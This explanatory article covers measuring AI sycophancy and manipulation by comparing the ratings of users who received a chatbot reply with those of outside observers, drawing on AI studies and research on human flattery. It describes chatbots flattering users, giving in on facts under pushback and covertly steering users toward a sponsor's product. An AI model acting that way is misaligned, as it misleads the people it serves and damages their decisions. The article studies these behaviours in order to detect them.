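# Comparing recipients' and observers' ratings of the same AI output to detect sycophancy and manipulation

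## Recipients, observers and the difference between their ratings

The person who asked an AI system for a reply can rate it, and so can outsiders who read the exchange afterwards. The difference between their ratings might measure flattery or manipulation. For example, a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, the chatbot calls it brilliant, and the user rates the reply 7 out of 7. Three strangers read the same exchange and rate the reply 4 on average. The rating gap is the user's rating minus the strangers' average, here 3 points.

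The praise may have swayed the person it addressed. The strangers also read the word "brilliant", but it wasn't about their own plans. Experiments on human flattery lend this explanation some support, since flattered people tend to like the flatterer more than witnesses do.

Two other explanations fit the ratings equally well, and neither requires that flattery misled anyone. The reply may have suited this user, who perhaps already knew the plan's faults and wanted encouragement to start writing it up. In that case, her 7 is a fair rating for her. Or the strangers may have lacked facts. If she has a signed contract with a first customer and never mentioned it in the chat, "brilliant" is more reasonable than it looks to them, and their 4 is too low.

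Observers may lack facts that the recipient has, which can make their ratings less reliable. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. A language model played the user, worked from a full statement of what that user needed, and rated the results from 1 to 5. Two human annotators rated 990 outputs each on the same scale. They saw the dialogue, the final answer, the titles and addresses of the open browser tabs and sometimes a profile of the user, but not the full statement of need. The simulated user's ratings separated successful outputs from failed ones better than the annotators' ratings did. The more likely reason is that the simulated user had the full statement of need. Vanity is an unlikely reason, because the simulated user was a program with no plan of its own to be proud of.

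### Terms

A *recipient* is the person for whom an AI system produced an output and who then rates it. An *observer* is a person with no stake in the exchange who reads and rates the same output. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) calls the two kinds of rating "first-party" and "third-party" evaluation. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) calls the user's ratings "subjective" and the outsiders' ratings "objective". "Objective" is too strong, because an observer's rating is also an opinion, and the study's three outsiders agreed with one another only weakly. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, was below 0.25 on every question.

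In ordinary English, *sycophancy* implies a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collects definitions from five online dictionaries, which mostly describe servile or insincere praise of powerful people for the flatterer's own gain. Research on AI largely uses the word for the behaviour, regardless of motive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines it broadly as agreeing with users even when agreement is not warranted. Here the word covers agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant.

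"Warrant" is the hard part of that definition. Anyone can look up whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, as a user might claim, but there is nothing to look up when a user describes a quarrel with a sister, and much of what people now ask chatbots is of this kind. The rating gap is attractive partly because it needs no answer key. It uses the opinion of uninvolved people in place of a correct answer, so any flaws in that opinion also affect the measurement.

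*Manipulation* means influencing someone by hidden or unfair means toward an end they have not accepted. Definitions differ in what they emphasize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, while *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) stresses an undisclosed objective the user has not consented to. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. They distinguish harm in the process, which is present in any attempt to manipulate, from harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the target worse off.

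Whether influence is hidden is, on its own, a poor test of manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) asks what has to stay hidden. If it is how the influence came about, then any unlabelled persuasive text from an AI system counts as manipulation, which is far too broad. The test also misses some important forms of manipulation that are not hidden at all.

The rating gap can miss manipulation when the chatbot's aim is hidden. Suppose a chatbot steers a user toward a sponsor's product with a polite, well-reasoned recommendation. If the user and an observer who doesn't know about the sponsor both rate it 6, the gap is zero even though the manipulation worked on both of them.

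*Personalization* means fitting a reply to one user's real needs, knowledge or preferences. It can look very much like sycophancy. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who wants to put all his retirement savings into a single cryptocurrency. A generic sycophantic reply calls this a great idea. A tailored one says it is a great idea given his expertise in finance and the care he showed in past conversations. Du and colleagues expect the tailored reply to do more damage, because it uses true details about the user to raise his confidence in a bad decision. They offer this as a proposition for testing and report no experiment on it. The example does show that a reply can match a user's background and still fail to serve his interests.

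### Experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy

Measuring sycophancy requires a definition, but definitions vary across the field. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and then surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or closely related topics. Of these, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The researchers also rated 24 short descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The table gives a selection, with the standard deviation showing how widely the ratings spread around the average.

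| Behaviour of the model | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Gives the user unwarranted praise | 1.74 | 1.35 |
| Affirms the user's feelings whether or not that is appropriate | 1.40 | 1.52 |
| Omits feedback that could hurt the user's feelings | 0.39 | 1.67 |
| Uses language that conveys deference | 0.21 | 1.41 |
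| Mirrors the user's communication style | −0.27 | 1.17 |

Nearly everyone considers caving in on a fact sycophantic. Experts' ratings of leaving out the painful part of feedback average close to neutral but vary widely, with experts on both sides. Ye and colleagues found that when a model favours the user's opinions, experts call it sycophantic whether the model does so openly (1.13 on average) or by framing and omission (1.20). When the behaviour concerns the user as a person, they rate open praise and validation as sycophantic (1.15), but deference, softening and a comforting tone as barely so (0.14).

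The experts' ratings were much more reliable when averaged over the whole group. The average across all 106 experts had a reliability of 0.960, where 1 would mean that the ratings reflect only real differences between the behaviours. For a single expert, the reliability was 0.184. By the standard formula for pooling raters, that implies about 0.40 for a panel of three, the size of the panel that rated the business plan. The experts were mostly academics, two thirds of them were in the United States, and they were judging one-line descriptions, so this figure does not carry over directly to strangers reading a chat. It is still a reason not to rely heavily on the average of three people's answers to "how sycophantic was this?"

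The disagreement also appears between benchmarks. Ye and colleagues point to SycEval and ELEPHANT, which rank the same models in opposite order. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests whether a model validates users and accepts their framing when they ask for advice.

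A 3-point gap between recipients' and observers' ratings on "how good was this reply?" doesn't show what the chatbot did wrong, if anything, so researchers need to name the behaviour they are looking for before they report a gap. To detect unwarranted praise, they can ask both groups whether the praise was deserved. Missing criticism is harder to detect because observers would have to notice that it was left out.

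### Why the observer is usually missing

Du and colleagues note that human flattery tends to happen in meetings, classrooms and social gatherings, where bystanders can go along with it or ridicule it. A chatbot conversation normally has only one human in it, so no bystander can react at the time, although the company may store the log and a developer may read it later. The person the chatbot has just praised also gives the rating, because the thumbs-up button is on their screen.

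Asking recipients whether a reply was biased seems to be a poor substitute for using observers. Stanford University (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI and called both kinds objective at the same rate. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, remarked that users know models flatter. That general knowledge evidently did not help participants much in judging the replies they received, at least when they were asked about objectivity.

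Researchers therefore have to create an observer by giving the transcript to a stranger, usually a paid online worker. The stranger has only the transcript, and so is a poorer witness than the colleague in the meeting, who may well know the business and the person who wrote the plan. So when recipients and observers rate a chatbot's output differently, the observer's lack of facts is a more pressing explanation than it is with human flattery.

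Studies that hire outside raters tend to lack ratings from the recipients. Svikhnushina and Pu knew of only one public dataset in which chatbot users had rated their own conversations. The other collections of live chats they considered had ratings only from outsiders.

### Three kinds of evidence

Few AI studies have both recipients' and observers' ratings of the same outputs, and many that seem relevant have only part of this data. The cases fall under three labels.

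A *true pair* comes from a paired design, in which recipients and observers rate the same outputs on the same questions. In a study by Numaya and colleagues, online workers chatted with one of two language models for about ten turns and rated the conversation on five-point scales. Three outsiders then answered the same questions about 96 of the 314 conversations, and were told to judge as if they were the user. Svikhnushina and Pu created another paired design by collecting outsiders' ratings for conversations in a public dataset. The users in that dataset had been acting out emotional situations assigned by the researchers, so they had less at stake than someone with a real problem. Neither team set out to measure flattery. With a true pair, it is valid to subtract one group's ratings from the other's, but the difference does not explain why the groups disagreed.

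An *indirect comparison* sets recipients' ratings beside an outside standard, but the outputs or the questions differ. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), an early statement of the distinction between first-person and third-party judgement, contains an example. People solved crossword puzzles with help from several language models and found TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the rest. Yet it significantly improved the accuracy of their letters on only one puzzle of five, and on another they did worse with it. Perceived help differed from actual help, but the comparison is indirect because the standard was letter accuracy and no observer rated the same replies for helpfulness.

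In the Stanford experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. The later version of the paper reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Together, the two figures suggest that people like replies that are more agreeable than those a human would give. The gap between recipients' and observers' ratings can't be calculated from these figures, because the 9% compares recipients with other recipients and the 49% compares models with humans.

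An indirect comparison can also show almost no difference between recipients' and observers' ratings. In *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, some of the people who had recorded messages dropped out, and their replacements rated conversations they had not produced. With translation quality and several other factors held constant, the two groups' usability scores differed by only 0.009 points (p = .873). The comparison is indirect because the groups rated different conversations, but it suggests that being an outsider need not by itself lower a rating. The translations contained no assessment of the speakers, so they could not flatter anyone.

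A *one-sided study* has only one kind of rater. Rehani and colleagues built their questionnaire from the answers of 877 people who read other people's conversations with a chatbot. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) also used outsiders, who read transcripts of conversations with chatbots that recommend things such as products or films. Pooled ratings of accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction were moderately reliable. Ratings of rapport and humanness were much less so, and many of the separate questions ended up measuring one general impression of quality. This makes the gap between recipients' and observers' ratings harder to measure for rapport, which is where one would expect flattery to have an effect.

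In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) collected ratings from recipients. They gave one language model different instructions to produce an "objective" version, which put accuracy before agreement, two sycophantic versions and a baseline with no special instructions. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer in a benchmark test, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Perhaps people mark down disagreement when it challenges their own view. Or perhaps the objective version was curt, despite instructions to stay respectful, and observers reading the transcripts would have marked it down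 too. Naveed and Fain had no observers read the transcripts, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

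## How the rating gap is calculated and what can produce it

If Naveed and Fain had also hired observers, they could have subtracted the observers' ratings from the users' ratings for each version of the model. To interpret the difference, a researcher needs to know what else can raise or lower a recipient's rating, and which of those things also affect an observer's rating.

### What goes into each rating

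A simple model treats a rating as a sum of several parts. For the recipient:

*recipient's rating = shared quality + flattery effect + personal fit + private context + recipient leniency*

Shared quality is the reply's value to any reader. The flattery effect is the number of points that unwarranted praise or agreement adds to the recipient's rating. Personal fit is the extra value the reply has for the recipient because of her needs and preferences. Private context is the change in her rating due to facts the observer doesn't have. Leniency is a rater's tendency to give everything high or low marks.

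For the observer:

*observer's rating = shared quality + a × flattery effect + observer leniency*

*a* is the flattery's effect on observers' ratings as a fraction of its effect on the recipient's. If *a* is 0, the praise doesn't change observers' ratings, and if *a* is 1, it raises them as much as the recipient's. It can also be negative, when observers find the praise embarrassing and rate the reply lower. Rehani and colleagues suggest a reason to expect *a* to be below 1: people usually think that what they say makes sense, so a reply that agrees with them seems appropriate to them. Their raters were all observers, and they leave the comparison between recipients' and observers' views to future work.

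Subtracting the observer's rating from the recipient's removes the shared quality and leaves:

*rating gap = (1 − a) × flattery effect + personal fit + private context + (recipient leniency − observer leniency)*

Treating the gap as a flattery score can rank chatbots in the wrong order, as two invented cases show. In both, the reply has a shared quality of 4 and everyone is equally lenient. The first chatbot doesn't flatter, but its reply suits the user (1 point) and she knows facts that make it better than it looks to observers (1 point). She rates it 6 and observers rate it 4, so the gap is 2. The second chatbot flatters heavily, which adds 2 points to the observers' ratings as well as the user's. They all rate the reply 6, so the gap is 0.

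The terms can also cancel. If flattery raises a user's rating by 1 point and missing her needs lowers it by 1 point, there is no gap, even though the reply has both faults. When *a* is negative, the gap is larger than the flattery effect. For example, if observers take off half a point for every point that flattery adds to the recipient's rating, 2 points of flattery produce a gap of 3 points.

### Subtracting the gap for plain replies

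Leniency is the easiest of these terms to deal with. Recipients and observers may differ in it for ordinary reasons, for example because the observers are paid workers who have already read dozens of transcripts that day. In a study by Müller and colleagues, 117 usable raters scored transcripts of one person recommending films to another, on 18 questions. When the analysis made no allowance for some raters being stricter than others, the reliability of a single rating was zero on 17 of the 18 questions. With that allowance, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across all 18. The raters agreed to some extent about which conversations were better, but differences in their strictness had hidden this.

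The relative gap removes leniency by using each group as its own baseline. Researchers collect ratings of agreeable replies and of plain replies to comparable requests, work out the rating gap for each kind, and subtract the plain gap from the agreeable one. If recipients give half a point more than observers to everything, the half point appears in both gaps and disappears. What remains is:

*relative gap = (1 − a) × extra flattery in the agreeable reply + any difference in personal fit and private context between the two replies*

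A recipient's leniency cancels out of the relative gap only if it raises the ratings of plain and agreeable replies equally. On a 7-point scale, a generous recipient who gives a plain reply 6.5 on average has almost no room to rate an agreeable one higher, which makes the relative gap too small. Personal fit and private context may not cancel either. For example, a signed contract with a first customer makes praise of a business plan more deserved, which raises the recipient's rating of the agreeable reply, but it may not change their rating of a reply that only lists next steps.

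The relative gap depends on which reply is treated as plain, and the model's ordinary output may already be sycophantic. On a benchmark of survey questions about language technology, Naveed and Fain found that the baseline version, with no special instructions, agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. Their participants did not rate either sycophantic version significantly better than the baseline on respect, trust or satisfaction. A study that used the baseline as its plain reply could therefore find a relative gap near zero simply because both replies were sycophantic.

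Using a version told to disagree has the opposite problem, because recipients may rate it lower out of annoyance at being challenged. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* has a better design. Its neutral AI presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and has the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style as the sycophantic AI. Two of the studies add an AI that challenges the user. With all three, a researcher could see whether recipients' and observers' ratings differ when the AI agrees, when it challenges, or in both cases.

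### A worked example with two extra groups of raters

The relative gap still combines the effects of flattery, personal fit and private context. Two more groups of raters can help separate these effects. *Informed observers* read about the recipient's context and goals before rating the reply. *Substitute recipients* receive the same reply as though it had been written for them. The numbers below are invented and use a 7-point scale.

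| Raters | Agreeable reply | Plain reply | Agreeable minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Substitute recipients | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| Informed observers | 5.0 | 5.1 | −0.1 |
| Observers | 4.6 | 5.0 | −0.4 |

The rating gap is 1.4 for the agreeable reply (6.0 − 4.6) and 0.2 for the plain one (5.2 − 5.0), so the relative gap is 1.2. The last column shows that recipients prefer the agreeable reply by 0.8 and observers prefer the plain one by 0.4, which also gives a relative gap of 1.2.

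Informing the observers lowers the relative gap by 0.3, to 0.9, because the agreeable reply looked worse to people who didn't know the facts. Substitute recipients then differ from informed observers by 0.7. If both groups had the same briefing, the difference is that the substitutes believe the reply was addressed to them. The remaining 0.2, between the real recipients and their substitutes, could come from personal fit or from flattery so closely tailored that it works on only one person. The ratings alone are not enough to determine which.

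So in this example, 0.7 of the original 1.2 points is the part most likely to be due to flattery. A study with only ordinary observers would have reported the full 1.2.

### How far the extra groups can be trusted

Context made the observers in the example kinder, but it can also make them harsher. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an LLM judge rate the safety of health and financial advice from three leading models on a 7-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a profile of a particular user, written by professionals in health care and finance. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, heavy debts and nobody to help them, ratings of the same replies fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, ratings stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers did not check the judge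 against human raters, so the exact sizes of these changes mean little, but the direction was the same for all three models and in both fields.

This complicates the term for private context. A user may know that she is in debt and still not connect it with the cheerful investment advice she has received. Suppose she rates the advice 6, an observer who doesn't know about the debt rates it 5, and one who does rates it 3. The gap is 1 with the uninformed observer and 3 with the informed one, so most of it is missed when the observer lacks context.

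If the recipient writes the observer's briefing, her account of the quarrel with her sister will probably be one-sided, and an observer who relies on it may find the chatbot's one-sided support reasonable. It would help to collect the briefing before she sees the reply, so that the reply can't influence it, and to ask for specific facts instead of a story. Kempermann and colleagues used a fixed list of 14 factors for their profiles. Relying on users to put the relevant facts in the chat seems to be insufficient. When the researchers added up to five facts to the user's request, choosing those that users said they would disclose or those that professionals thought most relevant, the scores with and without the full profile still differed.

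Substitute recipients have a different weakness. People can value something more because they believe it was made for them, even when it doesn't flatter them. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, 102 adults received painful heat on the forearm while a machine supposedly delivered a current that reduced the pain. Some heard that the machine was adjusted to their genetics and physiology, others only that it worked in general. The "personalized" sham gave more relief in the larger, preregistered sample of 85, although the effect was small (standardized difference 0.20, confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36). Webb (2005), in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?*, sent 205 smokers either standard booklets on quitting or "placebo tailored" ones that appeared highly personalized. Smokers who received the placebo-tailored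 booklets evaluated them more favourably and made more progress towards quitting.

Neither experiment involved chatbots, but they suggest that a substitute recipient would rate a reply higher than an informed observer would, even if it contained no praise. This is another reason to include plain replies in the comparison. If believing that a reply is personal raises the ratings of both agreeable and plain replies by 0.3, the increase cancels out of the relative gap. In the invented example, the substitutes and the informed observers both rated the plain reply 5.1, so there was no such increase to remove.

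Some replies also can't be reused with a substitute. A reply that mentions the sister by name won't convince anyone else that it was written for them, and one that assumes the wrong facts will get low ratings for reasons unrelated to flattery. Researchers could have everyone write an essay on the same topic and then swap the feedback, or use only replies general enough to suit many people. Both designs mostly test generic flattery, and the substitutes' ratings reveal less about a chatbot's praise the more closely that praise is tailored to the recipient.

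### Why one conversation isn't enough

A conversation can have any number of observers but only one recipient. Adding observers averages out the random variation in their ratings, but any random variation in the recipient's rating, because she was tired or misread the scale, remains in the rating gap.

Suppose that the random part of a recipient's rating has a standard deviation of 1.3 and that of an observer's rating 1.0, that three observers read each transcript, and that all the errors are independent. Averaging three observers divides the variance of their error by three, and the variances of independent errors add up. The standard error of one conversation's gap, meaning the typical size of the chance error in it, is therefore:

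*√(1.3² + 1.0²/3) = √(1.69 + 0.33) ≈ 1.4*

The agreeable reply in the worked example had a gap of 1.4. If that gap came from a single conversation, it would be about one standard error from zero, and a chatbot that never flattered anyone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in six. Hiring more observers barely reduces the standard error, which is still 1.3 with thirty of them.

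Averaging over more conversations makes the estimate more precise. The mean gap over 100 conversations has a standard error of about 0.14, a tenth of the figure for one. The relative gap is the difference between two such means, so with 100 agreeable and 100 plain conversations its standard error is about 0.20. A relative gap of 1.2 would be about six times its standard error, too large to be plausibly due to chance. The rating gap can therefore measure a system over many conversations, but it can't show whether a particular reply flattered a particular user.

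The parts of the relative gap are harder to measure than the whole. With 100 conversations of each kind, the 0.3 for missing context has a standard error of about 0.12, because that comparison has three people on each side. Personal fit and highly tailored flattery would show up in the 0.2 that separates recipients from their substitutes, but with one substitute per conversation its standard error is about 0.26, too large to distinguish the 0.2 from zero. A study would need around 1,300 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

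A fixed number of observer readings generally gives a more precise mean gap when researchers spread the readings over more conversations. On the same assumptions, 300 readings give the mean gap a standard error of 0.14 if they cover 100 conversations with three observers each, and 0.09 if they cover 300 conversations with one observer each, though the second design needs 200 more recipients. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) explains the general method for this kind of planning and applies it to recordings such as brain waves and heart rate. Researchers first estimate how much of the variation comes from each source, then use those estimates to work out how many measurements of each kind they need. For the rating gap, the sources would include conversations, recipients and observers.

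All these figures are somewhat optimistic. They assume that the true gap is the same in every conversation, and if it varies, the standard error of the mean is larger. They also assume that errors are independent, which isn't true if the same three observers read everything. If those three are strict, all 100 gaps will be too large by the same amount, and adding more conversations won't correct the error. Having each observer rate both agreeable and plain replies removes most of the problem, because the observer's strictness then cancels in the relative gap.

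### The reliability of difference scores

Psychologists have long been suspicious of measurements made by subtracting one score from another. Their concern is reliability, the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences and not error. When both ratings have the same spread, the reliability of the difference is:

*(r₁ + r₂ − 2r₁₂) / (2 − 2r₁₂)*

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two ratings, and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives this formula for scores before and after a treatment, and it applies equally well to ratings from a recipient and a panel of observers.

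The gap's reliability can be low. For ratings of satisfaction, Müller and colleagues put the reliability of a single outsider at 0.30 and that of about five outsiders at 0.69. The standard formula for pooling raters gives 0.56 for a panel of three. If recipients' ratings have a reliability of 0.60 and correlate 0.3 with the panel's, the reliability of the gap is (0.60 + 0.56 − 0.60) / 1.4 = 0.40. If the correlation is 0.5, it drops to 0.16. For rapport, a single outsider's reliability was only 0.15, so a panel of three reaches about 0.35, and the gap has a reliability of 0.25 even at the lower correlation.

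The gap becomes less reliable as recipients and observers agree more. *The reliability paradox* explains why, using psychological experiments in which researchers subtract one condition from another. Subtraction removes whatever the two measurements have in common. If both groups notice that some replies are much better than others, that real variation disappears from the gap, and error makes up a larger share of what is left.

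McEnturff, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing raw score difference, multilevel modeling, and structural equation modeling methods*, cover the more general case of any pair of people, such as spouses. Their formula allows the ratings to have different spreads and correlated errors. They also compared subtraction with two more elaborate methods on simulated data. Subtraction did about as well as one and better than the other, so replacing it seems to offer little benefit for this purpose.

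Researchers can measure a system's average gap even when individual gaps have low reliability. Suppose a chatbot raises every user's rating exactly 1 point above the observers'. The true gap never varies, so all the variation between measured gaps is error and their reliability is zero. Yet the average over enough conversations is very close to 1. *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (1993) explains that reliability depends on how large the real variation is relative to the error, while the power to detect an average difference depends on their absolute sizes. A developer can therefore compare two versions of a model by their mean gaps, but individual gaps with low reliability are a poor way to identify the users the model has flattered most.

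Researchers make a related mistake when they use the gap to predict something else, such as whether users went on to make bad decisions. A correlation between large gaps and bad decisions could come entirely from the recipients' ratings. *Adolescent Loneliness and Social Skills*, which compares teenagers' views of themselves with their classmates' views of them, points out that a difference score forces the two ratings to have effects of equal size in opposite directions, so it uses a regression that includes each rating separately. The same approach would show whether the observers' ratings help to predict bad decisions.

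### Asking both groups the same question

The model assumes that recipients and observers are rating the same thing. McEnturff and colleagues describe this as a condition to confirm before calculating any difference between two people. Identical wording is necessary but not sufficient, because "How good was this reply?" may mean "Did it help me?" to the person who asked for help and "Is it well written?" to a stranger. Narrower questions, such as whether the praise was deserved, are less open to different interpretations.

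The point of view observers are told to take matters even more than the wording. Numaya and colleagues told outsiders to judge as if they were the users, and Müller and colleagues told theirs to take the perspective of the person looking for a film. This is sensible for estimating users' satisfaction cheaply but bad for detecting flattery, because an observer who expects the user to enjoy the praise will give the reply a high rating on the user's behalf. In the model, the instruction pushes *a* towards 1. The strangers who gave the business plan's "brilliant" review a 4 might well have predicted that the plan's author would give it a 6. Her rating of 7 would then be 3 points above their own rating but only 1 point above their prediction.

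It is better to ask observers separately how they rate a reply and how much they expect the user to like it. If they rate it low but expect the user to like it, they have probably noticed the flattery. If they rate it high and expect the user to like it, the flattery may have worked on them too, or there may have been none.

Recipients, too, can report both what a chatbot did and what they would have preferred. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people held 200 conversations with unnamed chatbots, mostly about everyday and personal topics, and answered yes-or-no questions about both after each turn. Eleven language models then predicted these answers from the transcripts. All of them were more accurate about what the chatbot had done (at least 83% correct) than about what the participants preferred (77% to 83%). Human observers might do better or worse, but it makes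 sense that a chatbot's conduct is easier to judge from a transcript than a stranger's wishes. If recipients and observers agree that a chatbot praised the user and disagree only about whether the praise was welcome, the gap looks more like a difference in preferences. If the recipient doesn't notice the praise, flattery becomes a more plausible explanation.

### Labels, roles and second ratings

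Recipients usually know that they are talking to an AI, and observers should know it too. Rehani and colleagues cite some evidence that labelling a sympathetic reply as human or AI-written changes how people perceive it. Neither group should know which replies the researchers designed to be agreeable. Naveed and Fain took a similar precaution in another part of their work, where a language model graded participants' emails without being told which version of the AI had helped or whether a draft was the first or the last. Researchers can't hide a reply's tone from observers, but they can avoid telling them that the study is about flattery. Observers who are looking for flattery will find more of it, which lowers *a* and inflates the gap.

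People who choose to confide in a chatbot probably differ from people who are paid to rate transcripts. For example, they may like chatbots more. Randomly assigning people to be recipients or observers makes the two groups similar on average before the study begins. Even then, spending ten minutes explaining a problem may make recipients more generous to the reply. Researchers should also randomly assign recipients to get agreeable or plain replies, and collect ratings of every conversation. If recipients can choose which conversations to rate, they may skip the ones that bored them, and this kind of selection has distorted the gap in at least one real dataset.

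Even with random assignment, long conversations are also hard to compare, because a user whom the chatbot has just praised may write a different next message from one who has received a neutral answer. After several turns, the agreeable and plain conversations are no longer about quite the same thing, so observers who read both are comparing two users' behaviour as well as two styles of reply. Using a single request with a single reply avoids this problem but misses any flattery that builds up over time.

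Finally, recipients can rate the same reply twice. If the pleasure of being praised fades within a week, a second rating should fall towards the observers' average. But by then the user may have followed the advice and seen how it turned out, which makes her better informed but means her two ratings are no longer comparable. Ratings may also drift for no particular reason, so a study should include plain replies here too, to measure how much ratings change without praise.

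Debriefing recipients is faster. The researchers tell them that some replies in the study were written to agree with whoever asked, then request a new rating. Everyone should get this notice, including those who received plain replies, because the suggestion of flattery may itself lower ratings. If ratings fall by 1 point for the agreeable replies and 0.3 for the plain ones, the extra 0.7-point drop could mean that recipients hadn't noticed the flattery until they were told about it. It could also reflect embarrassment, since people who learn that a compliment may have been automatic have reason to appear less pleased with it than they were.

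## Experiments on people who are flattered and people who watch

Psychologists compared the reactions of flattered people and onlookers decades before today's AI chatbots. They usually call the flattered person the "target", who corresponds to the recipient of an AI reply. The social psychologist Edward Jones argued in a 1964 book that people mostly ingratiate themselves to get something, such as a loan, a raise or a good grade. *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (Jones, Stires and colleagues, 1968) compared the two groups' judgements directly.

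The psychologist Roos Vonk describes the usual design in an encyclopedia entry, *Ingratiation*. Some participants meet a person who ingratiates himself with them. For comparison, others meet a person who doesn't, or watch the same ingratiating behaviour directed at someone else. If recipients and observers each rate both the ingratiating person and the non-ingratiating one, the study produces the four averages needed to calculate the relative gap.

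In the meta-analysis *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on ratings of the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much people liked the ingratiator. Both effects depended on several factors, including how transparent the ingratiation seemed and whether the person judging was its recipient or an observer.

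If the difference between liking and performance also holds for chatbots, recipients' and observers' ratings should differ more on "How much do you like this assistant?" than on "How good was this reply?" Most experiments on human flattery ask people to rate the flatterer, so they may overstate the gap that a study of individual replies would find.

Vonk's experiments, published in 2002, examined why ingratiation works. According to ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*, she found that college students generally liked people who praised them, whether or not they thought the praise was true. In her encyclopedia entry, Vonk writes that observers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, while recipients are less suspicious. Flattery of a superior is especially easy for observers to recognize because the flatterer obviously depends on that person. She adds that people often ingratiate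 themselves without realizing it.

### Job interviews

Some studies of job interviews use ratings from the interviewer whom the candidate is trying to impress, while others use ratings from an observer. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) is a meta-analysis of 18 articles that uses this difference. Impression management covers everything people do to control how others see them, including boasting and flattery. The table shows how strongly candidates' use of these tactics correlated with their interview ratings, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

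| Candidate's tactics | Interviewer gives the rating | Observer gives the rating |
|---|---|---|
| All tactics | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) |
| Tactics aimed at the other person, such as flattery and agreement | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.33) | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) |
| Tactics about oneself, such as self-promotion | 0.30 (0.21 to 0.40) | 0.13 (−0.19 to 0.46) |

For flattery and agreement, the observers' correlation is a little under half the interviewers'. If we could safely treat these correlations as effects on ratings, the *a* in the model of the rating gap would be about 0.4, so flattery would raise observers' ratings about 40% as much as it raises recipients'.

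The comparison is indirect because interviewers and observers rated different candidates in different studies. Candidates also used the tactics more often in the studies where interviewers gave the ratings. The observers' overall figure is based on only eight results, from 943 people. Judging from the confidence intervals, the difference between 0.27 and 0.11 is about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

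Peck and Levashina tested two opposite predictions. Interviewers might be more easily swayed than observers because they have to ask questions, respond and form a judgement all at once. Or they might be harder to sway because taking an active part in a conversation makes people pay closer attention. The results favour the first prediction.

The difference between interviewers and observers is at least as large for self-promotion (0.17) as for flattery and agreement (0.12). The interviewer's vanity can't explain why self-promotion works on her, because a candidate who boasts is praising himself. This suggests that interviewers differ from observers partly because they are busy, although the observers' figure for self-promotion is very imprecise.

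Peck and Levashina also ask whether raters should ignore impression management. If a candidate for a sales job charms the interviewer, the interviewer has learned something relevant to the job, and her higher rating may be the fairer one. The same question arises with personal fit. They suggest that if impression management only distorts ratings, one person should ask the questions and another should give the rating.

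### Too busy to be suspicious, or eager to believe

In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) attribute the difference between recipients and observers to how much attention each can spare. A customer has to talk to the salesperson and think about the purchase, while an observer has time to wonder why the salesperson is being nice. When the salesperson's motive was obvious, both groups took it into account. When it was less obvious, busy customers rated the salesperson as more sincere than observers did.

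According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, praise before a purchase made the sales motive obvious in the experiments, while praise afterwards made it less so. Reminding busy customers of persuasion motives in an unrelated context made them more likely to suspect the salesperson. They evidently knew that salespeople flatter, but didn't think of it while they were busy.

Vonk's explanation is that people like to think well of themselves, so they have a reason to accept praise and no reason to examine it closely. An observer gets no such benefit from believing a compliment to someone else.

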